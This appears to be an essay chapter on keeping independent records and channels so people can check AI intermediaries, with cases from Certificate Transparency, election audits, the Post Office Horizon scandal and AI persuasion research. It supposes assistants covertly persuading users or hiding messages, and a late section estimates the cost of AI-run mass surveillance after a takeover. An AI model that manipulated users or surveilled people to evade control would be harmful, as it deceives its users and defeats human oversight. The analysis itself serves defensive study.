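The most capable open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. A controller can download the model Ben uses and test distortions on it. But he may not know which model that is or what instructions Ben gives it, so he'd find it harder to prepare a message that passes the model's check.

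A small model is most useful for questions whose answers Ben can check. He could ask it to list everyone who pledged to refuse, with the time of each message, and compare the list with the chat. If he asks whether a message is manipulative, he can't check the answer this way.

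## Records kept by institutions

Ben can check whether a summary is accurate by comparing it with the chat. But every message in the chat reached him through the same app, so to check whether the chat is complete, he needs a record kept somewhere else, such as a sheet that each tenant signed in the lobby.

Institutions keep records so that people who have never met can act on the same facts. A tenant who missed the meeting can read in the minutes that the group voted to refuse. A membership list establishes who can vote, and so whether twenty-five votes are a majority. A vote count gives the losing side a reason to stop arguing, because they expect everyone else to accept the count too.

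Court rulings and land titles help even when people live in different cities. Suppose a judge rules that the landlord gave one tenant too little notice of a rent increase. Ana can send the case number to a tenant in another of the landlord's buildings, who can read the ruling without having to trust her. Tenants might also find each other through a record. In England and Wales, the Land Registry publishes a free list of the properties that companies own, so a company's tenants can look up its other buildings and knock on doors there.

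A public record also brings people closer to common knowledge, since everyone knows that everyone else can look it up. But they don't know who has looked it up, whereas people in a room can see each other listening.

Records can also expose false information made up by an AI. In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Avianca's lawyers and the judge looked for the decisions and couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

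### When a record limits an intermediary

Avianca's lawyers could catch the court decisions ChatGPT had invented because they checked them against existing records. Judges had written the real decisions without ChatGPT's help, and courts, libraries and competing publishers all held copies. If someone had added a new decision to only one collection, it would no longer have matched the others.

The tenants' pledge sheet can meet the same conditions. If people sign it by hand, the app plays no part in making it. If an AI compiles the list of pledges from the chat, the list and the summary may agree only because both omit the same people, which is a common-cause failure.

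Ana shouldn't keep the only copy, because then the landlord would only need to get hold of one sheet of paper. Five tenants could photograph it, though that helps less if all five phones store their photos with the same company.

People can rely on a paper record that could be altered, as long as someone would notice the change. This is why they number pages, sign in ink and read totals aloud. Copies also help, because a forger who changes one makes it disagree with the others.

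The record also limits the assistant's control only if someone reads it directly. If all the tenants ask the same assistant what is on the sheet, the assistant could leave out the same thirteen names as before.

Even a good record often can't help in time. A court may take a year to rule on a rent increase that the tenants must pay in five days. Records are also much more useful to Ana for establishing what has happened than for predicting whether Ben will keep his word next week.

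### Logs that reveal rewriting

Engineers have built a record for the web that makes tampering unusually easy to detect. When a browser connects to a site, it checks a *certificate*, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, most of which can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google, and someone used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Google had no public list of certificates where it could have seen the false one.

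Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google specified in 2013, provides that list. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, and since 2018 Chrome has refused new certificates without proof of submission. The logs are *append-only*, meaning operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

The evidence comes from *hashes*, short fingerprints that a hash function computes from files of any size. Changing one letter of a file, such as a tenants' log of eight pledges, gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

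1. The log's computer hashes each pledge, which gives eight fingerprints.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two, and then a single fingerprint called the *root*.
3. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

If the operator later changes the third pledge, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint above it, including the root. Anyone who kept the old signed root can tell that something has changed.

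Carla can check that her pledge is in the log without downloading all of it. She hashes her pledge to get its fingerprint, then asks the operator for three others: the fingerprints of the pledge paired with hers, the next pair, and the other half of the log. She combines these with her own and checks whether the result matches the signed root. She needs one more fingerprint each time the log doubles, so a log of a billion entries requires about thirty.

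She can also check that the operator has only added to the log. When four more tenants pledge, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to a fingerprint of the four new entries. If the operator gives her that fingerprint, she can combine it with the old root and check that the result matches the new root. It wouldn't match if the operator had dropped one of the first eight pledges.

The operator could still keep two logs, showing Ben one with twenty-five pledges and Carla one with twelve. Each log would pass every check on its own. To catch this, Ben and Carla have to compare signed roots, preferably over a channel the operator doesn't control. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, those signatures prove the cheating to anyone. If the logs differ in length, Ben and Carla can ask for proof that the longer one contains the shorter one, which the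 operator won't be able to give.

This comparison is the weakest part of Certificate Transparency in practice. Engineers proposed ways for browsers to swap roots automatically, but none came into wide use. Browsers instead require each certificate to appear in logs run by more than one operator, and a fairly small number of organisations watch the logs closely.

Recording an entry in a public log doesn't verify that it's true. Someone could add a false pledge in Ana's name, and it would stay there. But Ana could find it and would know it was false, whereas only Ben would see a forged message on his phone, and he might not know it was forged.

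Public certificate logs protect a domain owner only if she checks them. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that the certificate authority Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, learned only in September 2025 that the Croatian authority Fina had issued twelve unauthorised certificates, starting in February 2024, for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up websites. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring didn't alert it.

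### Paper ballots and the 600-ballot check

Elections face the same problem with higher stakes. Computers usually count the votes, and few voters could inspect the software. In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST proposed a test. They call a voting system *software-independent* if an undetected error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in who wins. The software may still be wrong, but any error that changes the winner must be detectable using something outside the software.

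Paper ballots can do this if people examine enough of them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot. With a *risk limit* of 5%, an audit has at most a 5% chance of approving a wrong outcome.

BRAVO, a method that Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, uses a running score. Suppose the computer reports that the winner beat her only opponent by 55% to 45%. Officials start the score at 1. Each time they draw a ballot for the winner, they multiply the score by 1.1, which is 55% divided by the 50% they would expect in a tie. When they draw one for the loser, they multiply it by 0.9. They can stop once the score reaches 20.

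If the election had been a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so the average score would stay at 1. The 5% arises because a score that averages 1 and can't go below zero can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. If it reached 20 more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. If the reported winner actually lost, the score tends to fall, and reaching 20 is even less likely.

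If the reported count is right, the score grows slowly. Multiplication is easier to follow in logarithms, where it becomes addition. An average ballot adds

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005.

The score's logarithm has to rise by ln(20), or about 3, so officials need roughly 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 ballots on average. The last ballot usually takes the score slightly past 20, and allowing for that raises the average to 608.

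The number of ballots needed hardly depends on how many people voted. Six hundred are enough on average for a city of 50,000 voters or a country of 50 million, as long as officials draw them at random from all those cast. The margin matters much more. A 60–40 result needs about 150 ballots and a 51–49 result about 15,000.

All this assumes that the paper shows what voters wanted. In some places a machine prints the ballot after the voter chooses on a screen, and the voter is supposed to check it. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters catch errors in a 2020 study, using a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 6.6% of participants told a poll worker. An audit would have confirmed the altered ballots. Officials also have to keep the ballots safe until the audit, or someone could swap them for ones that match the computer's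 count.

Georgia ran a very large check of this kind after the 2020 presidential election, counting all 5 million ballots by hand because the margin was only about 12,000 votes. The count confirmed the winner and turned up several thousand ballots that some counties had missed. Many of the loser's supporters still believed he had won. They could check the audit's evidence, but most people have to hear about an audit from someone else, and they may not trust that person.

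### The Post Office and its Horizon computers

Britain's Post Office relied for two decades on a record that met almost none of these conditions. Its local branches are mostly small businesses run by *subpostmasters*, who sell stamps and pay out pensions under contract. From 1999 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make it up.

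Some of these losses didn't exist. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's findings (2025) concludes that Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. It also finds that some Post Office staff knew or should have known, yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In his opening statement to the inquiry (2022), its counsel, Jason Beer, counted 844 prosecutions between 2000 and 2015 that relied at least partly on Horizon, and 705 convictions. About 10,000 people now qualify for compensation.

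Subpostmasters could see very little of the record the Post Office used against them. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in north Wales, had worked with till systems before. In December 2000, Horizon showed an unexplained difference of more than £6,000. He printed reports on till receipts many metres long and traced about £5,000 of it to entries that wrongly appeared twice, but he couldn't trace the remaining £1,182.81. *First Witness Statement of Alan Bates* (Bates, 2024) recounts that he refused to pay because he would not accept liability for "uncheckable data". The Post Office eventually wrote the sum off, then ended his contract in 2003 without giving a reason.

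Fujitsu, meanwhile, held a full record of every transaction. It could also change a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, could at first find any mistake in her accounts by laying out the cheques and pension slips at the end of the day. In late 2003, Fujitsu installed a card machine, and soon afterwards she had a shortfall of £2,082 that she couldn't find on paper. The shortfall doubled when she followed the helpline's instructions for correcting it.

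Until 2005, subpostmasters could set a disputed sum aside in the accounts with a manager's approval. The Post Office then removed this option, so subpostmasters could no longer record a dispute in Horizon. Hamilton couldn't open the next day without confirming that she had the cash Horizon showed, so she confirmed it, and the Post Office prosecuted her. She told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the Post Office's lawyers offered to drop a theft charge if she admitted fourteen counts of false accounting, repaid the money and didn't mention Horizon. Years later she learned that the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

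The courts should have provided an independent record, but they mostly copied the error into their own. English law presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters couldn't get that evidence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it observed that each successful prosecution had seemed to reinforce Horizon's reliability. The hundreds of guilty verdicts weren't independent confirmation, because they all relied on Horizon's data.

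### Being told you are the only one

The subpostmasters also all dealt with the Post Office and rang the same helpline, but few knew subpostmasters elsewhere. According to Beer, when subpostmasters asked whether others had reported similar problems, the Post Office denied it. An auditor told Hamilton in 2006 that she was the only one who had ever had trouble with Horizon. She believed him and thought she was going mad. Yet in 2002 the Post Office had told Bates that its reply to him was late because it needed a consistent response to "all such cases".

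Subpostmasters already had a national federation, but it was little help. Bates told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that at one federation meeting, officials led a man out after he said he had lost his branch over Horizon. At another, an official tried to stop Bates from speaking, and Bates got his turn only because the local chairman stepped in. A High Court judge later found that the Post Office effectively controlled the federation, so it was not the separate channel it had appeared to be.

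Bates tried other routes. In 2003 he started a website, got a letter into the local paper and covered his branch door with a poster of it. The following year he wrote to the trade magazine Computer Weekly.

Hamilton's isolation ended when she was sentenced in February 2008 and newspapers reported her as a thief. A former subpostmistress in Bournemouth rang her the next day to say the same thing had happened to her. A man from the next village came to see her. Neighbours who had gone to court to support her searched the web and found others all over the country. In April 2009 the local MP, James Arbuthnot, learned of her case through a constituency coffee morning, as he confirmed to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024).

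The following month, Computer Weekly published an investigation into the cases of seven subpostmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk*, the Post Office had told each of them that nobody else was having problems. Bates valued the article because it put several cases side by side. That November, Hamilton met seventeen subpostmasters in the village hall at Fenny Compton in Warwickshire and heard stories identical to her own. They formed an alliance, and about 555 people eventually sued. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions.

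Bates and Hamilton gave evidence many years after the events, and the 2025 volume contains no findings about individual cases. But letters from the time support much of Bates's account, and the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, accepted the general pattern.

Horizon gives some support to the case for redundancy, since phone calls, a magazine and a meeting in a village hall defeated a powerful company's account of the facts. But almost nine years passed between Bates's first shortfall and the meeting at Fenny Compton, and another ten before the settlement. Success also depended partly on luck. Hamilton became easy to find because the Post Office had prosecuted her and a newspaper had printed her name. Someone who quietly paid a false £800 shortfall out of her savings left nothing for the others to find.

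The Post Office kept subpostmasters apart without intercepting their messages. Only its side could inspect the record, and its staff told each subpostmaster that no one else had the problem. An assistant that answers millions of people privately could keep them apart in the same way, by telling each of them that it has no other reports of their problem.

### Records that AI writes

AI now writes many of the records that people would use to check an AI. As with voting machines, people should be able to detect a mistake in the software from evidence outside it.

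Transcripts often meet this test only while the recording still exists. In *Careless Whisper*, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper software. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, such as adding violence to a harmless story. If a tenants' meeting consists of 120 passages of similar length, each with an independent 1% chance of an invention, there is a 70% chance of at least one. Newer systems may well do better. But the Associated Press reported in 2024 that Nabla, which sells a Whisper-based tool for writing doctors' notes, deleted the original audio, so a patient who disputes a sentence in a note has only her memory to rely on.

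Police reports matter more than most records because prosecutors, judges and insurers rely on them without having seen the events themselves. In 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, began selling Draft One, software that drafts a report from the camera's audio. The officer then edits and signs the report.

Some mistakes are easy to catch. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested report-writing software, one draft said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. An officer is much less likely to notice if the software changes "he reached for his coat" to "he reached into his coat", a difference that could matter a great deal to a jury.

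In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, didn't keep its drafts. Axon had designed it that way, and one of its product managers explained that the company didn't want to create more "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without a draft to compare with the signed report, a court couldn't tell whether a mistake came from the software or the officer.

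When an officer writes a report from memory, the footage is a separate source to compare it with. If software writes the report from the footage, the two will usually agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the report is accurate. An officer who reads the draft before recalling the event may also start to remember it the way the software described it.

California addressed the missing drafts with SB 524, a law in force since January 2026. Police must state in the report that they used AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. The law is sensible, and the drafts are small text files that take little space to store. A saved draft makes later changes visible, but it can be wrong from the start, so a defence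 lawyer would still need the footage and the time to watch it.

Tenants who let an AI take their minutes could use the same rule. Ana could keep the recording until the group has approved the minutes, and ask for corrections that week instead of waiting for the next meeting. If some tenants object to being recorded, someone should take notes by hand.

### Old web pages are disappearing

People also use the web as a record, for example when a tenant wants to know what the landlord's site promised two years ago, but pages often disappear. In *When Online Content Disappears*, the Pew Research Center (2024) found that a quarter of sampled pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were no longer accessible by October 2023. For pages from 2013, the figure was 38%. It also found that 54% of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link in their references.

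A web page can also change without disappearing, and only its owner is sure to know. The best protection is a dated copy held by someone else. The main source of such copies is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that has saved about a trillion pages since 1996.

Some publishers now block the Archive because they worry that AI companies will use it to get articles that those companies can't take from the publishers' own sites. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported in January 2026 that 241 news sites in nine countries blocked at least one of the Archive's crawlers, the programs that collect pages. USA Today Co. owned 87% of those sites. The New York Times was also blocking the Archive, and the Guardian had limited the Archive's access.

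The publishers' worry is reasonable, since AI developers have trained models on pages from the Archive. But blocking the Archive leaves each publisher holding the only full copy of what it printed. If a newspaper changed an old article about the landlord, readers might have no way to prove it. Publishers could instead let the Archive save pages now and open them to the public later, or let several libraries hold copies that software can't collect in bulk.

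Relying on one archive is risky even without blocking. Attackers knocked the Internet Archive offline for days in October 2024. Nieman Lab found that the Archive's Wayback Machine saved far fewer copies of news homepages between May and October 2025 than earlier that year. The Archive attributed the drop to breakdowns in some of its collecting projects.

Copies held by other institutions have already proved useful. In early 2025, US government agencies removed thousands of web pages after the change of administration. Librarians at Harvard Law School had started copying the government's public data catalogue before anyone knew which pages the agencies would remove, and that February they released more than 311,000 datasets from it.

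## Influence that extra channels do not stop

Phone calls, signed sheets and archived pages protect a message or fact on its way to a person. They help much less if an AI has already changed what that person thinks.

Suppose Ben has spent months asking an assistant about his rent. It has never lied to him or hidden a message, but its answers keep returning to evictions and court costs. In the lobby, he tells his neighbours that refusing to pay would be reckless. This is his honest opinion, and anyone who phones him to check will hear it again. Extra channels only give Ben more ways to pass on what he picked up from the assistant.

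It wouldn't take many people like Ben to stop the refusal. In the original example, twenty-five households would each refuse if at least twenty others did. If assistants talk five of them out of it, each of the remaining twenty counts only nineteen others, so nobody refuses, even if every message arrives intact. A public meeting wouldn't help, because it would accurately show everyone that too few households were willing to refuse.

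### From the assistant to the dinner table

Sociologists described this route long before chatbots. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied how voters in an Ohio county decided in the 1940 presidential election, and came to suspect that the media reached many of them through other people. According to this hypothesis, the *two-step flow of communication*, ideas pass from the media to *opinion leaders*, the people others listen to on a subject, who pass them on with their own interpretation. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz later studied women in Decatur, Illinois, to find out who influenced whom about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz (1957) reviewed the research and judged that later studies had largely supported the hypothesis, while refining it considerably.

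If Ben is the neighbour people ask about rent law, an AI that influences him can also influence Mrs Duarte through him, even though she has never used an AI assistant. Radio also worked through opinion leaders, but everyone with a radio could hear the same programme and argue about it afterwards. Ben's neighbours can't hear what the assistant told him, and he may no longer remember which of his opinions came from it.

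The amount of influence that passes through other people varies. *The direct effects of media exposure on behaviors aimed at preventing COVID-19* followed people in Japan over a year of the pandemic. At first, media exposure affected their precautions both directly and through conversations with others. By the second survey, only the effect through conversations remained. By contrast, *Diffusion Dynamics of Energy Saving Practices in Large Heterogeneous Online Networks* found that organisations mostly reached individuals directly online. When individuals reposted an organisation's message, nobody reposted it again in more than 95% of cases.

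The two-step flow can also protect people. An opinion leader who thinks a claim is nonsense can stop it from spreading, which is one reason many researchers came to doubt that mass media could simply implant opinions. An assistant can weaken this protection by talking to the opinion leader and the followers separately. When the leader repeats the assistant's argument, a follower who has already heard it from her own assistant may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

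### What a fourteen-minute conversation can do

The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

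| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13–14 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

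The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the persuasive effect very closely. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and they seemed largely unable to tell the two apart.

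This is mildly reassuring about Ben's conversation with his neighbours at dinner. The AI made thirty-seven claims on average, and Ben can't recite that many over a meal, so he will probably pass on a weaker version of its case. But his neighbours know and like him, which might make up for that. The participants were all talking to strangers, so the experiments can't show whether the weaker case or the familiarity matters more.

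The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation matters little if the tenants have until next year to decide, but most of its effect may remain if the rent is due in five days.

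An assistant that people use every day can try to persuade them more than once. Suppose the AI's effect fades at a steady rate, which would be about 17% a month, and a monthly chat restores it to its original size without adding to it. The effect would then stay between about 11 and 13 points. But it may fade fastest in the first few days, and people may tire of hearing the same argument. Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated conversations still need testing.

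Changing a rating is also easier than getting someone to risk eviction. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations raised the share of people signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so an AI could make the tenants less likely to act without changing their opinions of the landlord.

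### Changing the writer's mind

AI can also influence people who never asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

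*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, which found a similar shift towards the AI's position after people saw biased autocomplete suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the suggestions could nudge people who ignored them, and few people realise this is happening. Participants were surveyed straight after writing, so the experiments provide little evidence of how long the shift lasts.

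These experiments suggest that if a drafting tool softens Ana's pledge, she might come to agree with the softer version. If she does, a neighbour who asks her in person what she meant would also hear the softer version.

### Crowds that don't exist

An AI can also mislead people about what everyone else thinks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about *swarms* in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). These are groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts were detectable because they posted near-identical messages at the same times. A swarm could avoid this pattern by giving each account its own slang, posting hours and history.

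Schroeder and colleagues worry most about a false consensus. Agents could join many separate communities, argue for the same position in each one's own style, and like each other's posts. People would see agreement among seemingly unconnected strangers and move towards it. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a possibility, especially on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity. They also describe a more extreme and even more speculative scenario, in which swarms erode trust in courts and electoral commissions until the public accepts emergency rule.

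The cases observed so far are more modest, and none shows a swarm manufacturing a consensus and changing what a population did. The article cites deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It also describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. The network is probably aimed at software that collects text for training AI, so a tenant could meet its claims in an assistant's answer without ever seeing the sites. Hackenburg and colleagues add that covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public.

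In the best-studied older campaign, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. That is plausible, but limited attention also held them back, and AI doesn't give people more time to read posts.

Offline contact works well against a swarm because invented people can't come to a meeting. If the tenants' chat fills with new members who oppose the refusal, Ana can ask them which flat they live in. A citywide renters' group with 50,000 members can't check new members so easily. Its organisers might be unable to tell a swarm from a real burst of support, and could expel real renters by mistake.

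A swarm could also encourage the tenants to act too soon. If two hundred convincing fake tenants promise to withhold their rent on the first of the month, a few real tenants may withhold theirs and find themselves alone. For a landlord who wants to identify the organisers, this could be even more useful than hiding the early movers.

### Why an effect in a study isn't control of a population

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, and most listened for longer than they would to a stranger online. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuader first has to reach people, and that differences in how many people see a message usually matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

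The AI's persuasive advantage also depends on what it is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,267 people either discussed immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage with a chatbot or watched a 30- to 60-second human campaign advertisement. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than most of those Hackenburg and colleagues used, so current systems might do better. Still, campaign advertisements have run for decades without giving anyone control of the electorate.

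The tenants' refusal is an easier target than an electorate. A controller can concentrate on five households out of forty, or on the few people in a country who organise, without changing what most people think.

Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them may reduce its influence, although the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers knew in advance that a chatbot would promote some products, and a label marked those products as sponsored. They still chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, only slightly less often than shoppers without the warning. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, the rate fell to 40.7%. Secrecy may therefore reduce a manipulator's influence, but a secret manipulator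 can't be expected to label what it promotes.

Friends also correct each other. Ben might repeat that tenants who refuse always lose, and Carla might answer that her sister refused and won. This works better when their mistakes differ. Suppose each tenant estimates the chance that a refusal will end in eviction. Their personal errors are typically 20 percentage points in either direction, and an assistant has pushed everyone's estimate up by another 5. If ten tenants average their estimates, the typical personal error shrinks to 20/√10, or about 6 points. With forty tenants it is about 3. The shared error stays at 5 points however many people talk, so a large meeting could leave everyone more confident in a number that is still too high.

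If only half the tenants use that assistant, the average push is 2.5 points. The tenants can reduce it further by using different assistants, as long as those assistants aren't all biased in the same direction, or by looking at evidence that no assistant selected. Hearing from Carla's sister helps more here than hearing from another ten tenants who have read the same answer.

### Why people might be hard to manipulate

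In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021), who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, argues that evolution probably left few easy ways for an untrusted party to change how people act on something important, because our ancestors gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation. She notes that the CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

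Barnes's argument covers short contacts with parties people don't trust. She thinks friends and partners have much more influence, and that the time it takes to give each person individual attention limits persuasion today. AI could remove that limit. She imagines an assistant that is right whenever its users can check, for example about train times or recipes, so they also trust it on questions they can't check. Eventually they let it decide which news they see. In 2021 Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible well before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called her numbers "very made-up".

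Ben's resistance to a stranger who wants to talk him out of refusing therefore does little to protect him from an assistant he trusts because it has been right about his boiler, his taxes and his daughter's homework. The assistant could also use that trust to help him, and usually will if its developer wants to keep him as a customer.

In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to make public reasoning gradually worse, while defences also improved. He thought people would often use the tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs, and that even an effect of a few percentage points could matter to society. When a commenter asked which defences he meant, he mentioned structured debate, Wikipedia and the searchable record of online conversation, though he wasn't confident that debate would work. The commenter could see only two lasting defences: AI systems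 could learn to separate correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, or people could withdraw into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs. The argument about equally capable attackers and defenders also stalled on the first of these. Kokotajlo mostly agreed with the commenter about the long run.

A gradual decline would give researchers time to build defences. But without a sudden disruption, like the morning when Egyptians found their phones not working, people might never be prompted to turn to another channel.

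### Whether an AI could listen to offline talk

A controller who could hear dinner-table conversations would learn which arguments Ben repeats and which ones his neighbours laugh at, and could find out who is planning to act. Whether an AI could do this for a whole population depends on the cost of capturing the speech and the cost of processing it, which people often treat as one.

Processing everything people say looks affordable. If 8 billion people each spoke 16,000 words a day, they would produce 171 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) a day, at about four tokens for every three words. At $0.10 per million tokens, a price that some small commercial models had reached by 2025, processing all of it would cost $17 million a day, or $6.2 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per person. A model thirty times as expensive would cost about $187 billion a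 year.

Transcribing speech could cost more than having a small model read the transcript. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take almost 1.8 hours to say. If transcription costs four cents per hour of audio, it adds about $208 billion a year. Transcribing speech on people's phones could avoid much of this cost by using the owners' electricity.

In an online discussion of AI takeover, one participant suggested that an AI might watch everyone all the time, so that nobody could plan against it unnoticed. Another doubted that it would have enough computing power, at least at first. He guessed that an AI that had just seized control could process 10^16 tokens in six months, or about 5 tokens per minute for each of 8 billion people. By the estimate above, people speak about 15 tokens per minute on average, so such an AI could process only a third of what they say, even if it ignored everything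 they write.

He also acknowledged that his objection is weaker if the AI needs to watch only a tenth of humanity. It would then have about 48 tokens per person per minute, over three times what it needed. It could also run a small model over everything and use a larger one only on suspicious passages. Limited computing power might delay total surveillance by a new AI with little capacity to spare, but it is a poor long-term defence. It doesn't protect forty households at all, because reading everything a hundred tenants say would cost about $78 a year at the lower price.

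Capturing the speech is much harder. An AI can't process a conversation unless a working microphone is close enough to pick it up and can store or send the recording. Phones and other recording devices are already near many conversations, but a controller would need access to devices from several manufacturers, in countries whose governments might object. Constant recording drains batteries, and researchers who inspect phones and their network traffic might notice it. A phone in a coat pocket may pick up mostly fabric noise. For people who leave their phones at home or don't own one, somebody would have to install microphones and keep them working. The participant who raised the computing limit also thought the logistics would be "super brutal".

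Others expect this barrier to fall. The forum question *do you consider perfect surveillance inevitable* builds a case that it will become increasingly hard to avoid a world where everything 8 billion people see and hear is public. Another contributor expected people to receive very strong privacy rights instead. The participants in the takeover discussion disagreed less than they first seemed to, because one had in mind an AI that already commanded robots and many copies of itself, and the other an AI still trying to take control. The first AI could use its robots to install and repair microphones, which would solve much of the problem of capturing sound.

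Today a state with police and informers is much better placed to capture offline talk than an AI acting alone. Cheap automated processing means the state no longer has to find enough people to listen to its recordings.

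## Whether people switch when a channel fails or is tampered with

Other channels protect the tenants only if they use them. Suppose the group chat stops working, or its summaries leave out Ana's proposal. To organise the refusal another way, each tenant has to get through five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong with the chat.
2. Know another route, such as a second app.
3. Have the right people on that route.
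4. Decide that using it is worth the trouble.
5. Expect enough others to use it too.

Suppose 80% of the tenants who notice a problem know another route. Of those, 60% have the right contacts on it, 70% of those with the right contacts think switching is worth the trouble, and 60% of those willing to switch expect enough others to join them. If the app stops working and everyone notices, about 20% of the households switch, which is eight out of forty. If the app only leaves out Ana's message and 5% of tenants notice, about 1% switch, which is less than one household.

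Checking is easier than moving, because Ben can ring Ana without waiting for anyone else. With the same invented figures, at least one of Ana's thirty-nine neighbours will almost certainly ring her if the app stops working. If the app works but her message is missing, the chance is 48%. Even that figure assumes the neighbours notice independently.

The tenants' fallback plan of meeting in the lobby improves several steps at once. If everyone knows the plan, and 90% of those willing to go expect the others to come, twenty-five households show up during an outage, which is enough for the refusal. But if only 5% notice a problem, about one household shows up.

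### Free access to blocked news

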